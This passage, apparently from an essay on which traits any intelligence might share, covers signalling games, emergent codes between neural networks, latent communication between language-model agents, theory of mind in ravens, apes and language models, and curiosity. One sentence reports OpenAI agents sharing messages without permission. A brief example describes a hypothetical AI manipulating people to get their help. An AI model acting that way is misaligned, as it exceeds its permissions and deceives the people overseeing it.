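Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a general version for games in which the signaller's quality and the amount it asks for can vary continuously. In the simplest case, they write the signaller's fitness as B + T, where B is the benefit of what it receives and T is the effect of signalling on its fitness. For honesty to be stable, T must have the form

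T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

where q is the signaller's quality, z is the amount it asks for, ẑ is the amount the receiver does best to give, and ε is any positive number. If we add B to this and ignore the higher terms, most of it cancels and the signaller's fitness close to ẑ is

B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)²

The signaller therefore does best by asking for exactly ẑ. D(q) is how much an honest signal itself harms or benefits the signaller, and changing it doesn't change the best choice of z, so honest signals can be harmful, neutral or beneficial in themselves.

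Some evidence from animals fits this better than the handicap principle. Peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones, and begging calls burden young birds less than biologists had often assumed. But the proof concerns only whether honest signalling can be stable once it exists. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that a population might instead settle on partly or wholly dishonest signals.

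Under these models, communication is very likely wherever animals mate, raise young or compete for territory, because mates and relatives share some interests and even rivals may both prefer to avoid a fight. "Nearly always" seems a reasonable estimate for communication in this broad sense. "Required" would be too strong, because a solitary problem-solver could have no one worth signalling to.

### From signals to language

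Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and each call prompts listeners to hide in a way that suits the predator. Smit explains the calls by kin selection, since calling can spread through a population if it saves the caller's relatives. The result is much like Lewis's game with three states, each with its own signal and response.

A language, in Kershenbaum's sense, can communicate an unlimited number of concepts. Lewis's players can't do this, because they need a new signal for every new state and have to coordinate on each one. If signals can be combined, a hundred words for things and a hundred for actions give 10,000 two-word messages, and a rule that allows one message to become part of another removes the limit.

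Skyrms describes a small step in this direction. Two senders each see half of the information needed to identify one of four states. One sends red or green, the other sends blue or yellow, and the receiver uses the combination to choose among four acts. Selection can produce a perfect code, but isn't certain to. In another of his games, a signal has to pass through an intermediary. Simulated populations took a very long time to solve this from scratch, but much less time if the sender and receiver already had codes of their own. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) describes a similar process, *modular composition*, in which a simple signalling game becomes part of a more complicated one. These models make it plausible that complex communication could grow out of simple signals. But the receiver in the two-sender game only has to learn four combinations, and nothing in the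 game leads it to a general rule for new ones.

Kershenbaum infers language from technology. He told Quanta Magazine that a communication system flexible enough for a species that builds radio telescopes would probably be unlimited. He also sees signs that communication takes similar forms in distantly related species. When he slowed down a recording of a dolphin's whistle, it sounded rather like a wolf's howl. Both animals call over long distances in surroundings that distort sound, and varying the pitch preserves the message. Their signals have converged, but neither species has evolved language. Complexity is a poor guide to language too. Kershenbaum told Nautilus that much birdsong is very complex but probably means only "I'm a fit male."

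The opposing view is that language is a rare accident. Many animals are social, intelligent and vocal, yet as far as we know only the human lineage evolved language, so those conditions can't usually be enough. In Smit's account of how language began, walking upright changed the position of the larynx and freed the hands for gestures. Our ancestors also gained voluntary control over their voices, and infants came to learn from how others responded to their babbling. If language needed all of these, few lineages would have had them all.

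Language may still have been likely to evolve, since, as Mills and colleagues pointed out, the first species to evolve a trait can keep others from evolving it. But competition from humans can't explain why dolphins and parrots didn't evolve language during the millions of years before humans existed. Kershenbaum's argument therefore still works best as an inference from technology back to language.

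The linguist Noam Chomsky combines elements of both views. He argues that human language depends on one simple operation, Merge, which joins two items into a unit and can be applied to its own results. It can join "the" and "dog", then "saw" and "the dog", and so on. Chomsky thinks this ability appeared recently and only in humans. But he claims that any language, including an alien one, would share a recursive operation like Merge, because it is the simplest way to produce an unlimited number of expressions.

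This resembles Minsky's argument that every intelligence would discover the same arithmetic, and has a similar weakness. Which method is simplest depends on the machinery that carries it out, and another might be easier for a brain organised differently from ours. Even if Chomsky is right about the form of every language, it doesn't follow that many species will have one.

### Networks that invent codes

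Researchers can train networks to play Lewis's game, without natural selection or human text, to test which features of language come from the problem of communicating. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) gave a speaker network one of 1,000 inputs. The inputs varied in frequency much as words do in human languages, with the most common coming up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. The speaker sent a string of up to 30 symbols, and a listener network had to identify the input.

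The listener learned by ordinary gradient descent, but the speaker couldn't, because a choice between separate symbols doesn't change smoothly with the weights. The researchers estimated the speaker's gradient by trial and error, making a message more likely if the listener's error after receiving it was smaller than usual.

Many of the pairs learned to communicate with more than 99% accuracy, and the researchers analysed the codes of these pairs. In every human language that linguists have studied, frequent words tend to be short. The networks instead gave their longest messages to the most frequent inputs. The table shows average lengths, weighted by how often each input occurs, for codes with an alphabet of 40 symbols. The figure for English comes from its 1,000 most common words.

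| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Networks with a penalty for length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.40 |

Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages, but untrained listeners already represented long messages more distinctly from one another, so they were easier to tell apart. Speakers faced no penalty for extra symbols, so nothing favoured short messages. When the researchers added a penalty for each symbol, frequent inputs got shorter messages, as in human language. If the penalty was too large, the networks failed to learn a code.

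Short words for common things thus depend on speech taking effort and do not follow from communication alone. Chaabouni and colleagues cite experiments in which people, too, preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort.

Kershenbaum suggested to Quanta Magazine that astronomers look for alien language by searching signals from space for the statistical patterns of language. The networks communicated almost perfectly, but their code would fail a test based on word length. Such a test works better for evolved creatures, which must use energy to signal, than for machines that can transmit using almost none.

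Networks also don't automatically invent words that they can recombine. In 2017 Satwik Kottur and colleagues trained pairs of networks to exchange information about objects that differed in features such as shape and colour. The networks developed codes that worked, but most of the codes had no separate word for each feature. The codes became more systematic when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and one network's memory.

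Transmission between generations can create a similar pressure. In simulations that Simon Kirby published in 2001, each learner heard only some of the previous learner's expressions and had to work out the rest. A unique expression for a whole meaning was lost if the next learner never heard it, but a rule for combining parts survived because many expressions showed it. Grammar could therefore arise because learners hear only a small part of a language, even if selection doesn't favour grammar directly. Two networks that train together indefinitely never have to pass their code to a new learner, so there may be no pressure for it to become systematic.

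### Sharing internal states

These experiments used small networks that began without a language. Current AI agents are usually built on language models, which have already learned to communicate from human text. When a group of OpenAI's agents shared messages without permission in July 2026, for example, they used human language rather than inventing their own.

Recent research has tried to let such agents communicate without words. A language model represents what it is processing as large sets of numbers, called activations, and loses much of their content when it chooses a word. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method that pauses one model partway through its computation, combines its activations with those of another model and lets it continue. This improved results on coordination games and reasoning problems by up to 27% over communicating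 in language, with less than a quarter of the computation. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one agent sends a sequence of its activations instead of a written message, and a small trained component adapts them for the receiver.

However, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) points out that an improvement in accuracy can't show whether the receiver used information about the particular problem. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) tested this by changing the content that one agent passed to another. On tasks the receiver could already solve alone, it detected no benefit from content specific to the problem. It also criticises an earlier comparison in which text had seemed to be at a disadvantage, because the researchers had kept only the last 128 tokens (short pieces of text) of what an agent wrote. Agents that used the full text scored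 92.3 instead of 85.5 on a set of mathematics problems.

*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) used a task in which the receiver needed the other agent's information. One copy of a small language model read a passage containing the answer to a question, while another copy read the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy then received internal states from the first. The study tested both activations and the *cache*, a stored record of the text that a model consults as it writes.

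In the cache experiments, the second copy answered 18% of the questions correctly without help and 66.5% when it could read the full passage. Adding the first copy's cache to its own raised its accuracy well above 18% without any training. After a little training, it did as well as if it had read the passage itself. But when the researchers replaced parts of its cache with the most similar entries the same model had produced elsewhere, it got no questions right. With activations, however, overwriting the receiver's own worked better than adding to them. The researchers had to specify exactly where to put the activations, which a working system would have to find out for itself.

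This is good evidence that models can pass information to each other without words, at least when they are copies of the same model. When Deng and colleagues tried to share internal states between models from two different families, the receiver did no better than it had without help. Two models with different training histories are like Lewis's players before they have settled on a code. Training a connection between the models is one way to establish a code.

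*Beyond tokens* (2026), a review of eighteen such methods, finds no general advantage over text. It concludes that the methods are most promising for compatible agents when producing or reading text takes a lot of resources. Text remains useful because different systems can share it and people can check it.

Engineers can build a sender and a receiver together, which avoids the obstacle that led Kershenbaum to rule out telepathy in animals. Humans need words partly because they can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Identical machines could almost do this, so they might cooperate closely without ever having a reason to invent a language.

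## Ravens, apes and language models: theory of mind

The players in Lewis's signalling game can settle on a perfect code without either knowing that the other has a mind. An animal that competes with a clever rival may need more, because the rival's next move depends on what it wants and believes. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from these. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 article on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Researchers still disagree about chimpanzees, and now also about language models.

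### The false-belief test

Psychologists test for theory of mind with false beliefs, because an observer can often predict what someone with true beliefs will do just by looking at the world. For example, a person who wants a marble and knows where it is will go there. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) describes the Sally-Anne task, in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks a child where Sally will think the marble is. The right answer is the basket, and most children give it from about the age of four.

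Animals can't answer the question, so researchers watch what they do or track where they look. But an animal could predict that Sally will go to the basket without any idea of what a belief is, by following the rule "others search for a thing where they last saw it". It might have inherited this rule or learned it from watching others search.

Scrub jays show how hard it is to choose between the two explanations. They hide food and often move it later if another bird was watching. According to *After 150 years of watching*, Nicola Clayton and her colleagues think the jays take the other bird's perspective, whereas the sceptics Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli think the birds have learned to move food after being watched. Both explanations start from the jays' experience of hiding food and being robbed, and both predict the same behaviour.

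*An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes how the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed to separate them. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that differ in colour, one transparent and one opaque. It then meets other chimpanzees wearing them. It gets no cues from the wearers' eyes and has never seen how anyone behaves in such goggles. If it treats the two kinds of wearer differently, it must be using its own experience of how each pair affects sight.

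### Ravens and the peephole

*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) replaced the goggles with a peephole. Ravens hide food and steal from one another. When another raven is watching, they hide food faster and return less often to improve the hiding place, since touching it would draw attention.

The experiment used two rooms joined by windows with wooden covers. The researchers first recorded how each raven hid food when it could hear another raven in the next room, both with the windows open and with them covered. They then trained each bird to look through a peephole in a cover, watch a person hide cheese in the next room, and go round to find it. One of the ten ravens was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out. In the final test, the windows were covered, one peephole was open, and the next room was empty except for a loudspeaker playing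 a raven's calls and wingbeats.

In the peephole trials, the nine ravens hid food faster than they had with everything closed (P = 0.012) and returned less often to improve a hiding place (P = 0.024). They had no rival's gaze to respond to, and no raven had ever watched them through a peephole. Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that the birds generalised from their own experience of looking through it. The peephole trials did not differ significantly from those with the windows open, but a test on nine birds can easily miss a difference, and the difference in speed was close to significant (P = 0.08).

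The result also counts against an explanation based on stress. In *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* (2012), van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk built a computer model of jays that moved their food without representing what other birds could see. Bugnyar and colleagues take the stress explanation to predict that watched birds will hide more food and return to it more often, but the ravens did the opposite.

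A simpler possible explanation is that the ravens learned to associate an open peephole with company, because during training a person on the other side had called each bird by name and shown it cheese through the hole. The researchers also never tested an open peephole with silence next door, which would have shown whether the ravens guard food only when somebody might be looking.

Part of the room couldn't be seen through the open peephole, so a raven that could picture the view from the other side would have hidden its food there. On average, the ravens made 2.78 hiding places out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.297). They seem to know that a hole lets others see in, but perhaps not what others can see through it. The experiment is good evidence that ravens keep track of whether others can see, but it wasn't designed to test whether they understand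 false beliefs.

### Apes and the mistaken man

Apes failed false-belief tests for years. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) tried a test developed for infants, in which the subject only has to watch a film. They tracked the eyes of 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, and used stories about fights to hold the apes' attention.

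In one film, a person in a King Kong costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man fetches a stick and strikes the right haystack. In the test, the man sees Kong hide but then goes indoors, and Kong runs off while he is away. In half the versions, Kong first switches haystacks without the man seeing. The man comes out and walks down the middle, giving no sign of where he will turn. If an ape expects him to act on his belief, it should look at the haystack where he last saw Kong, even though it knows Kong has gone. A second film told a similar story about a stone under one of two boxes.

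The table shows where the apes looked first. Its last three rows come from later tests.

| Test | Where the man last saw it | The other place | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Boxes | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| Haystacks again, same apes | 19 | 12 | 9 |
| Boxes, apes that knew the man's view was blocked | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Boxes, apes that knew he could see through | 6 | 11 | 7 |

If the apes that looked at either place had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about 10% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 5 about 2% of the time. The repeat of the haystack test gave a result in the same direction but was not significant by itself (P = 0.28), although the two haystack tests combined were (P = 0.039). Krupenye and colleagues also swapped the roles of Kong and the man, but most of the apes stared at Kong and looked at neither haystack.

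An ape would look in the same places if it followed the rule that people search where they last saw a thing. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues therefore combined the film about boxes with Heyes's goggles test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). They showed some of their 47 apes an opaque cloth barrier, and the others a barrier that looked identical from a distance but was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched the same film, in which the man hides behind such a barrier while Kong moves the stone and takes it away. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque should expect him to be mistaken.

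The two groups of apes didn't differ in where they looked first (P = 0.46), but they did differ in how long they looked at each box. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the stone, while the others showed no clear preference. This difference was modest (P = 0.033) and rests on the 30 apes that looked at a box. Since both groups saw the same film, the original rule can't explain the difference. A sceptic can extend the rule by supposing that apes expect others to search where they last had a clear line of sight to an object, and that these apes had learned whether the barrier blocks the view, but each extension makes the rule more like an idea of seeing.

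Other tests of apes have given mixed results. Kano and colleagues report that chimpanzees failed a version of the goggles test in which they begged from a person wearing a mask, but passed one in which they could steal food from behind a screen. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) found that apes took a person's false belief into account when they helped. The infant test has also proved unreliable. Attempts to repeat it with human children and adults mostly succeeded when the person in the film saw the object's last move between the two hiding places, and mostly failed when the person missed it.

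Even a solid result wouldn't show that apes understand belief as adult humans do. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly describe a *minimal* theory of mind, which involves tracking only what another individual has encountered and where it last did so. This is enough to predict that Sally will go to the basket, but not to predict the behaviour of someone who is wrong about what a thing is, such as a person who takes a stone for an egg. Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes on mistakes of that kind.

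Ravens and apes therefore both seem able to track what others can see, and they probably evolved this ability separately. That makes it a reasonable candidate for a trait common among clever animals that compete with their companions. Understanding false beliefs is a much weaker candidate, because the evidence outside humans comes mainly from apes and is not strong.

### How many steps ahead it pays to think

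Individuals with theory of mind can also think about each other's thoughts about them. Suppose one player hides a coin under the left or right cup, choosing left 70% of the time, and another gets one guess. A seeker who guesses at random wins 50% of the rounds, while one who knows the hider's habit and always looks left wins 70%. The second seeker needs only to count the hider's past choices, which doesn't require theory of mind.

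A hider with *first-order* theory of mind works out that the seeker expects the coin to be on the left and switches to the right, so the seeker loses every round. A seeker with *second-order* theory of mind works out that the hider has thought about what the seeker expects, so it looks on the right and always wins. The players could keep adding orders like this without end.

Thinking further ahead can backfire, though. If the second-order seeker meets the original hider, who still picks left 70% of the time, the seeker will look right and win only 30% of the rounds, which is worse than guessing. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) points out that players therefore have to estimate how many steps their opponent thinks ahead. A hider can also avoid having to make this estimate by choosing left or right at random with equal probability, since no seeker can then win more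 than half the rounds on average.

Simulations suggest that theory of mind brings diminishing returns beyond the second order. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had artificial agents play four competitive games. First- and second-order theory of mind gave agents an advantage over opponents who thought fewer steps ahead, but higher orders added much less. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), by the same researchers, found a similar pattern in trading. First-order agents made better trades, and second-order agents did better still because they allowed for competing offers, but higher orders again added less.

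People rarely reason more than a few steps about other minds. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, used evolutionary game theory to work out how many steps of such reasoning would spread through a population. They found that selection could keep the number low even if deeper reasoning didn't need a larger brain. A sophisticated player has to learn what kind of opponent it faces from that opponent's moves, so it can't fully exploit a simple one. When players gained by cooperating, selection favoured fewer steps.

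These results make it plausible that competition produces some theory of mind, but they give no reason to expect aliens who reason ten steps deep. The pressure to develop theory of mind comes from opponents who adapt, so it should affect anything that learns by playing against them, whether or not it evolved.

Living in a large group may matter less for theory of mind than the social intelligence hypothesis suggests. In *Reading wild minds* (Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues, 2017), 39 primates from seven species played simple games against artificial opponents. Species with larger brains were more likely to play as if they were modelling the opponent, and group size made little difference. Seven species is a small sample, and even the best players fell short of human theory of mind.

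### Language models on the same tests

A network can learn something like the Sally-Anne task without any human text. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the moves of artificial agents in a small grid. In one experiment, an agent that could see only the squares near it had to visit a marked square before going to its favourite object. If the objects changed places in the meantime, out of the agent's sight, the agent headed for its favourite object's old location, and the network learned to predict this.

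This evidence can help separate the effects of gradient descent from those of copying humans, but it is limited. The researchers designed the network with one part for an agent's lasting character and another for its current mental state, and they trained it only to predict agents. The network may also have learned a rule about how far away the objects were when they moved, in which case the sceptics' argument about jays applies to it too.

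Language models have shown much broader abilities than ravens or apes, but there is also much more doubt about what those abilities mean. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. In the version of his paper published in 2024, he gave models 40 false-belief tasks. To pass a task, a model had to answer correctly on eight variants of the story, including some in which the character's belief was true. The smaller and older models passed none, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 passed 20%, and GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

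In one of Kosinski's stories, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". A woman who can't see inside reads the label, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. The model still answered that she would expect chocolate, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go.

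James Strachan and colleagues (2024) then gave several models and 1,907 people a wider set of tests, which also covered irony, hints and social blunders. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and hints but poorly on blunders, where one character says something hurtful without knowing it. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out that the speaker probably didn't know, but didn't give that as a definite answer. Meta's Llama 2 seemed to do better than people on blunders, but only because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story.

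More recent experiments have tested whether models use what they can state. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote short stories such as one about a shopper who picks up a closed can of crisps that has mould inside. OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always recognised that the shopper didn't know about the mould. But it often failed to apply such knowledge when predicting what people in these stories would do next, such as pay for the crisps or complain, and was right only 49.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 93.5% when the researchers reminded it of its earlier answer and told it to reason about the character's mind.

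Something similar happens when models have to choose actions. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Matthew Riemer and colleagues, 2025) found that models playing games such as rock, paper, scissors could often predict a partner's next move and still fail to choose the best reply, even when the partner always made the same move. In the hiding game, this would be like knowing that the coin is usually on the left but looking on the right. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, in which a player had to find out what someone knew and wanted in order to persuade them. People did better than o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. But the model did better than people when players knew the other party's preferences from the start, so planning was not its main difficulty.

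Newer models have replaced all of these, and the gap between stating what someone knows and using that information may have narrowed. These experiments are better evidence that such a gap can exist than of how large it is today. Ravens, by contrast, guard their food from a possible watcher but can't tell us what they think the watcher knows.

Researchers have begun to work out how a model keeps track of beliefs. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied a version of Meta's Llama 3. They used stories in which one character fills a bottle with beer, for example, and another fills a cup with coffee. By copying internal activations from one story into another and seeing how the answers changed, they traced the process step by step:

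1. The model labels each character, object and drink by its order in the story.
2. It stores the labels for a character, an object and a drink together.
3. When a question names the character and object, the model uses their labels to find the drink.
4. If the story mentions that one character can see the other, the model adds a further label, which lets it use what the second character did when it answers about the first.

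The same mechanism works when the names and drinks change, so the model is doing more than matching a familiar story. Like the minimal theory of mind that Butterfill and Apperly describe, the mechanism records who has encountered what. But the stories were very simple, and the model may handle jealousy or bluffing quite differently.

None of this can show that gradient descent would produce theory of mind without human text, in which people constantly explain one another's behaviour by what they believe and want. The text also includes many published copies of the Sally-Anne task with the answers. Changing the details of a test can show that a model has learned something general, as it does in the study of Llama 3, but the model may still have learned it from what people wrote. Researchers could learn more by removing talk of beliefs and desires from the training text, or by extending Rabinowitz's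 approach to learners that must deal with many kinds of agent and receive no human text.

Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that theory of mind should emerge in any system that learns to predict its surroundings, given enough data and capacity. Other agents are part of those surroundings, and they are much easier to predict if the system represents what they know and want. The argument applies only where there are agents worth predicting, so a network trained only on weather maps would gain nothing from theory of mind.

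### Understanding others and caring about them

A torturer may understand someone's pain as well as a nurse does. Theory of mind lets a creature or machine help others effectively, but also deceive them, so we need a separate reason to expect an intelligent creature or machine to care about anyone else.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes empathy from sympathy in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He thinks the human brain is too complicated for anyone to understand by building a theory from scratch. People instead predict others by making their own brains behave similarly, which he calls empathy. Sympathy also involves being hurt when another person is hurt and pleased when they are pleased. Yudkowsky suggests that it began with parents and siblings, whose wishes usually had something to do with their reproductive success, and then spread to allies who returned favours. Selection produced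 sympathy by modifying empathy, because a brain that already imitated others to predict them needed only a small change to share their feelings.

An AI could skip both stages. It could build a separate model of a person, as it might model an engine, and use it to predict how the person would respond to different actions. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine that wants only paperclips might smile at people to gain their help, but it would see them as devices with buttons to press. He thinks a significant fraction of intelligent aliens might have sympathy, but he doesn't expect it in every evolved species.

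However, an AI could still use empathy in Yudkowsky's sense. *EMOTE* (2024) describes an artificial agent that works out another agent's goals by comparing them with its own. It assumes that one agent's attraction to green balls may be like another's attraction to red ones. This helps the agent understand the other but gives it no reason to help.

Millidge argues that caring about others can arise by accident. An animal has a detailed picture of the world but only a few simple rewards, such as food and the absence of pain. It can't experience every situation, so its brain learns a *reward model*, which estimates the reward of a new situation from similar ones. A brain that represents pain efficiently will use much the same pattern of activity for the animal's own pain and for another's. The reward model may then treat another's pain as bad too, although it learned only from the animal's own.

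If this is right, empathy should be common among mammals and birds, and strongest towards those most like oneself. Millidge cites evidence for both, including experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever for food if pulling it gave another rat a painful shock. Evolution would have had to adjust this response, for example by weakening it towards rivals, but not produce it from scratch.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that further learning would soon remove the effect. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who likes tofu may expect to like feta, but will find out at the first bite. Similarly, an animal that sees another in pain finds that it isn't hurt itself, and its reward model updates accordingly. If the model at first rates another's pain at −6, and each such experience removes a tenth of the remaining error, the rating will be about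 −0.7 after 20 experiences. Adults can easily tell their own pain from someone else's, so something else must sustain their sympathy.

Millidge largely accepts this. In the discussion of his post, he suggests that the brain provides a real reward or penalty when the response occurs, depending on whether the other individual is a friend or an enemy. He agrees that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect if nothing protected it. But selection would have to build a mechanism that rewards an animal for a friend's happiness. His argument therefore explains what selection had to work with, but Byrnes is right that it doesn't explain why caring lasts.

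Learning could preserve caring if other people's happiness predicted one's own reward. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* tested this in four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, whose payments depended on another person's feelings. Participants came to care more about someone whose happiness had earned them money, and according to USC Dornsife, the researchers' college, the effect continued after the payments stopped. This is some evidence against the rapid correction Byrnes expects. But the participants already had human social motives, and the payments may only have directed those motives towards a particular person.

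Whether a network cares about others would then depend on what its training rewards. One commenter on Millidge's post pointed out that a flinch at another's injury may survive natural selection if it doesn't harm reproduction, whereas gradient descent would tend to remove any sympathy that made the network change its plans and score worse. A network that scores better when its partners do well might keep its sympathy, but it might equally learn to help them only to increase its own reward. A language model may also reply kindly to someone in distress just because it learned from the writing of people who would.

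## Curiosity in animals and trained agents

Anything that has to solve new problems needs information, so exploratory behaviour is one of the safer traits to predict. It is harder to say whether every intelligence would also want to explore for its own sake, because it may be possible to get the information without that desire. A network might investigate its surroundings without being curious, just as it might help others without caring about them.

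### When exploring pays

Suppose an animal feeds at a bush that yields 1 unit of food each turn. A bush of an unfamiliar kind grows nearby. There is a 20% chance that this bush yields 3 units every turn and an 80% chance that it never yields anything. The animal can stay where it is, or try the new bush once and then feed at whichever is better.

On the first turn, the new bush yields 0.6 units on average, which is 0.4 less than the old one. On each later turn, the animal has a 20% chance of getting 2 extra units, an average gain of 0.4. Over n turns, the net gain from trying the new bush is therefore

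0.4(n − 1) − 0.4 = 0.4n − 0.8

With ten turns left, the animal can expect 13.2 units if it tries the new bush and 10 if it doesn't. With two turns left, the choices are equally good on average, and with one left, trying the new bush yields 0.4 units less on average. The expected benefit of finding something out before choosing is called the *value of information*. A machine could do this calculation and go to the new bush without feeling anything.

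The calculation is easy because the numbers are given in the example, but a real animal doesn't know them. If the chance of a good bush were 2% instead of 20%, trying it would lower the average ten-turn total to 9.42. Trying it is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 5% (1 in 21), and an animal that has never seen such a bush can't tell whether the chance is that high. The animal also has many unfamiliar things to try, and what it learns about one may affect whether it should try another, so an exact calculation soon becomes far too long for any brain.

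Natural selection can avoid this problem. If animals that approached unfamiliar bushes left more offspring on average, genes that made unfamiliar things attractive would spread. The animals would then have a drive to explore, even though none of them had ever estimated a probability.

Experiments suggest that some mammals have a curiosity drive. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow argued that monkeys have a drive to manipulate objects, because they worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward.

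In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review these findings and give two reasons to doubt that the animals had merely learned that exploring leads to food. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a link. Also, things an animal has learned to associate with food lose their appeal if food stops following them, but the opportunity to explore stays attractive. However, rats, monkeys and humans may all have inherited the drive from an early mammal, so these findings are weak evidence of how often it would evolve.

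### Searching for the best reward function

Computer simulations can test whether a drive to explore would be useful to an animal that learns. In *reinforcement learning*, a reward function gives the agent a number for each situation, and the agent learns to behave in ways that increase its total reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, compared the reward function to the likes and dislikes that an animal inherits. They kept it separate from fitness, which stood for reproductive success, and looked for

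r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the life history of an agent that learns using r, F(h) is the fitness it achieves, and E is the average over many environments. One possibility is to reward fitness itself, so the best reward function can never do worse than that. The researchers wanted to know whether a different one could do better.

In their first experiment, each agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating increased its fitness, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions. Every function that outperformed the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, although drinking didn't directly increase fitness. The best penalty was small, because agents with a large one were so focused on avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

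The second experiment produced something like play. Food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions still rewarded agents for opening them. Agents with this reward function practised on the empty boxes and could feed efficiently as soon as food appeared, while agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn how. Other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

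In the later paper, Singh, Jonathan Sorg and their colleagues tested a reward for novelty. A worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent could see it only from that spot. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward function combined a reward for eating with a reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after 2 steps earned 0.5, and repeating it after 20 steps earned 0.95.

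| What the agent received reward for | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty, in the best proportion | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did worse than one that moved at random. It couldn't remember which corridors it had visited, and it learned to expect food where it had found some before, but the next worm could appear anywhere except where it had just eaten. Adding a reward for novelty kept the agent moving.

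An agent with a better memory would have needed that reward less. Singh and colleagues accept this, and say that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or an inability to sense where food is. They also quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by trying to maximise the number of their descendants. On this view, curiosity makes up for ignorance, so a mind that knew more could need less of it.

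The researchers searched through a set of possible reward functions rather than simulating evolution, and they included novelty in the foraging experiment because they expected it to help. The results therefore show that selection could favour a drive to explore, but not how likely such a drive is to arise. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection, because its simulated agents pass on their reward functions to their young with mutations, and die of hunger or old age.

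A drive to explore can also be harmful. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) points out that agents may abandon behaviour that helps them survive in favour of something newer, and that exploring for its own sake may not lead them to reproduce. As with thirst, selection would have to produce a drive that is neither too weak nor too strong.

### Intrinsic rewards in trained agents

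Engineers can give an agent a similar drive by adding an *intrinsic reward* for novelty, surprise or learning rather than for success at the task. One method is to count how often the agent has been in each situation and give it a reward of 1/√n on the nth visit, so the reward is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. This works in a small grid, but an agent that sees the world through a camera or a game screen almost never sees exactly the same image twice.

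Another method trains a network to predict what the agent will observe next and uses the size of the prediction error as the agent's reward. As the predictions improve in familiar places, the agent has to go somewhere else to get more reward.

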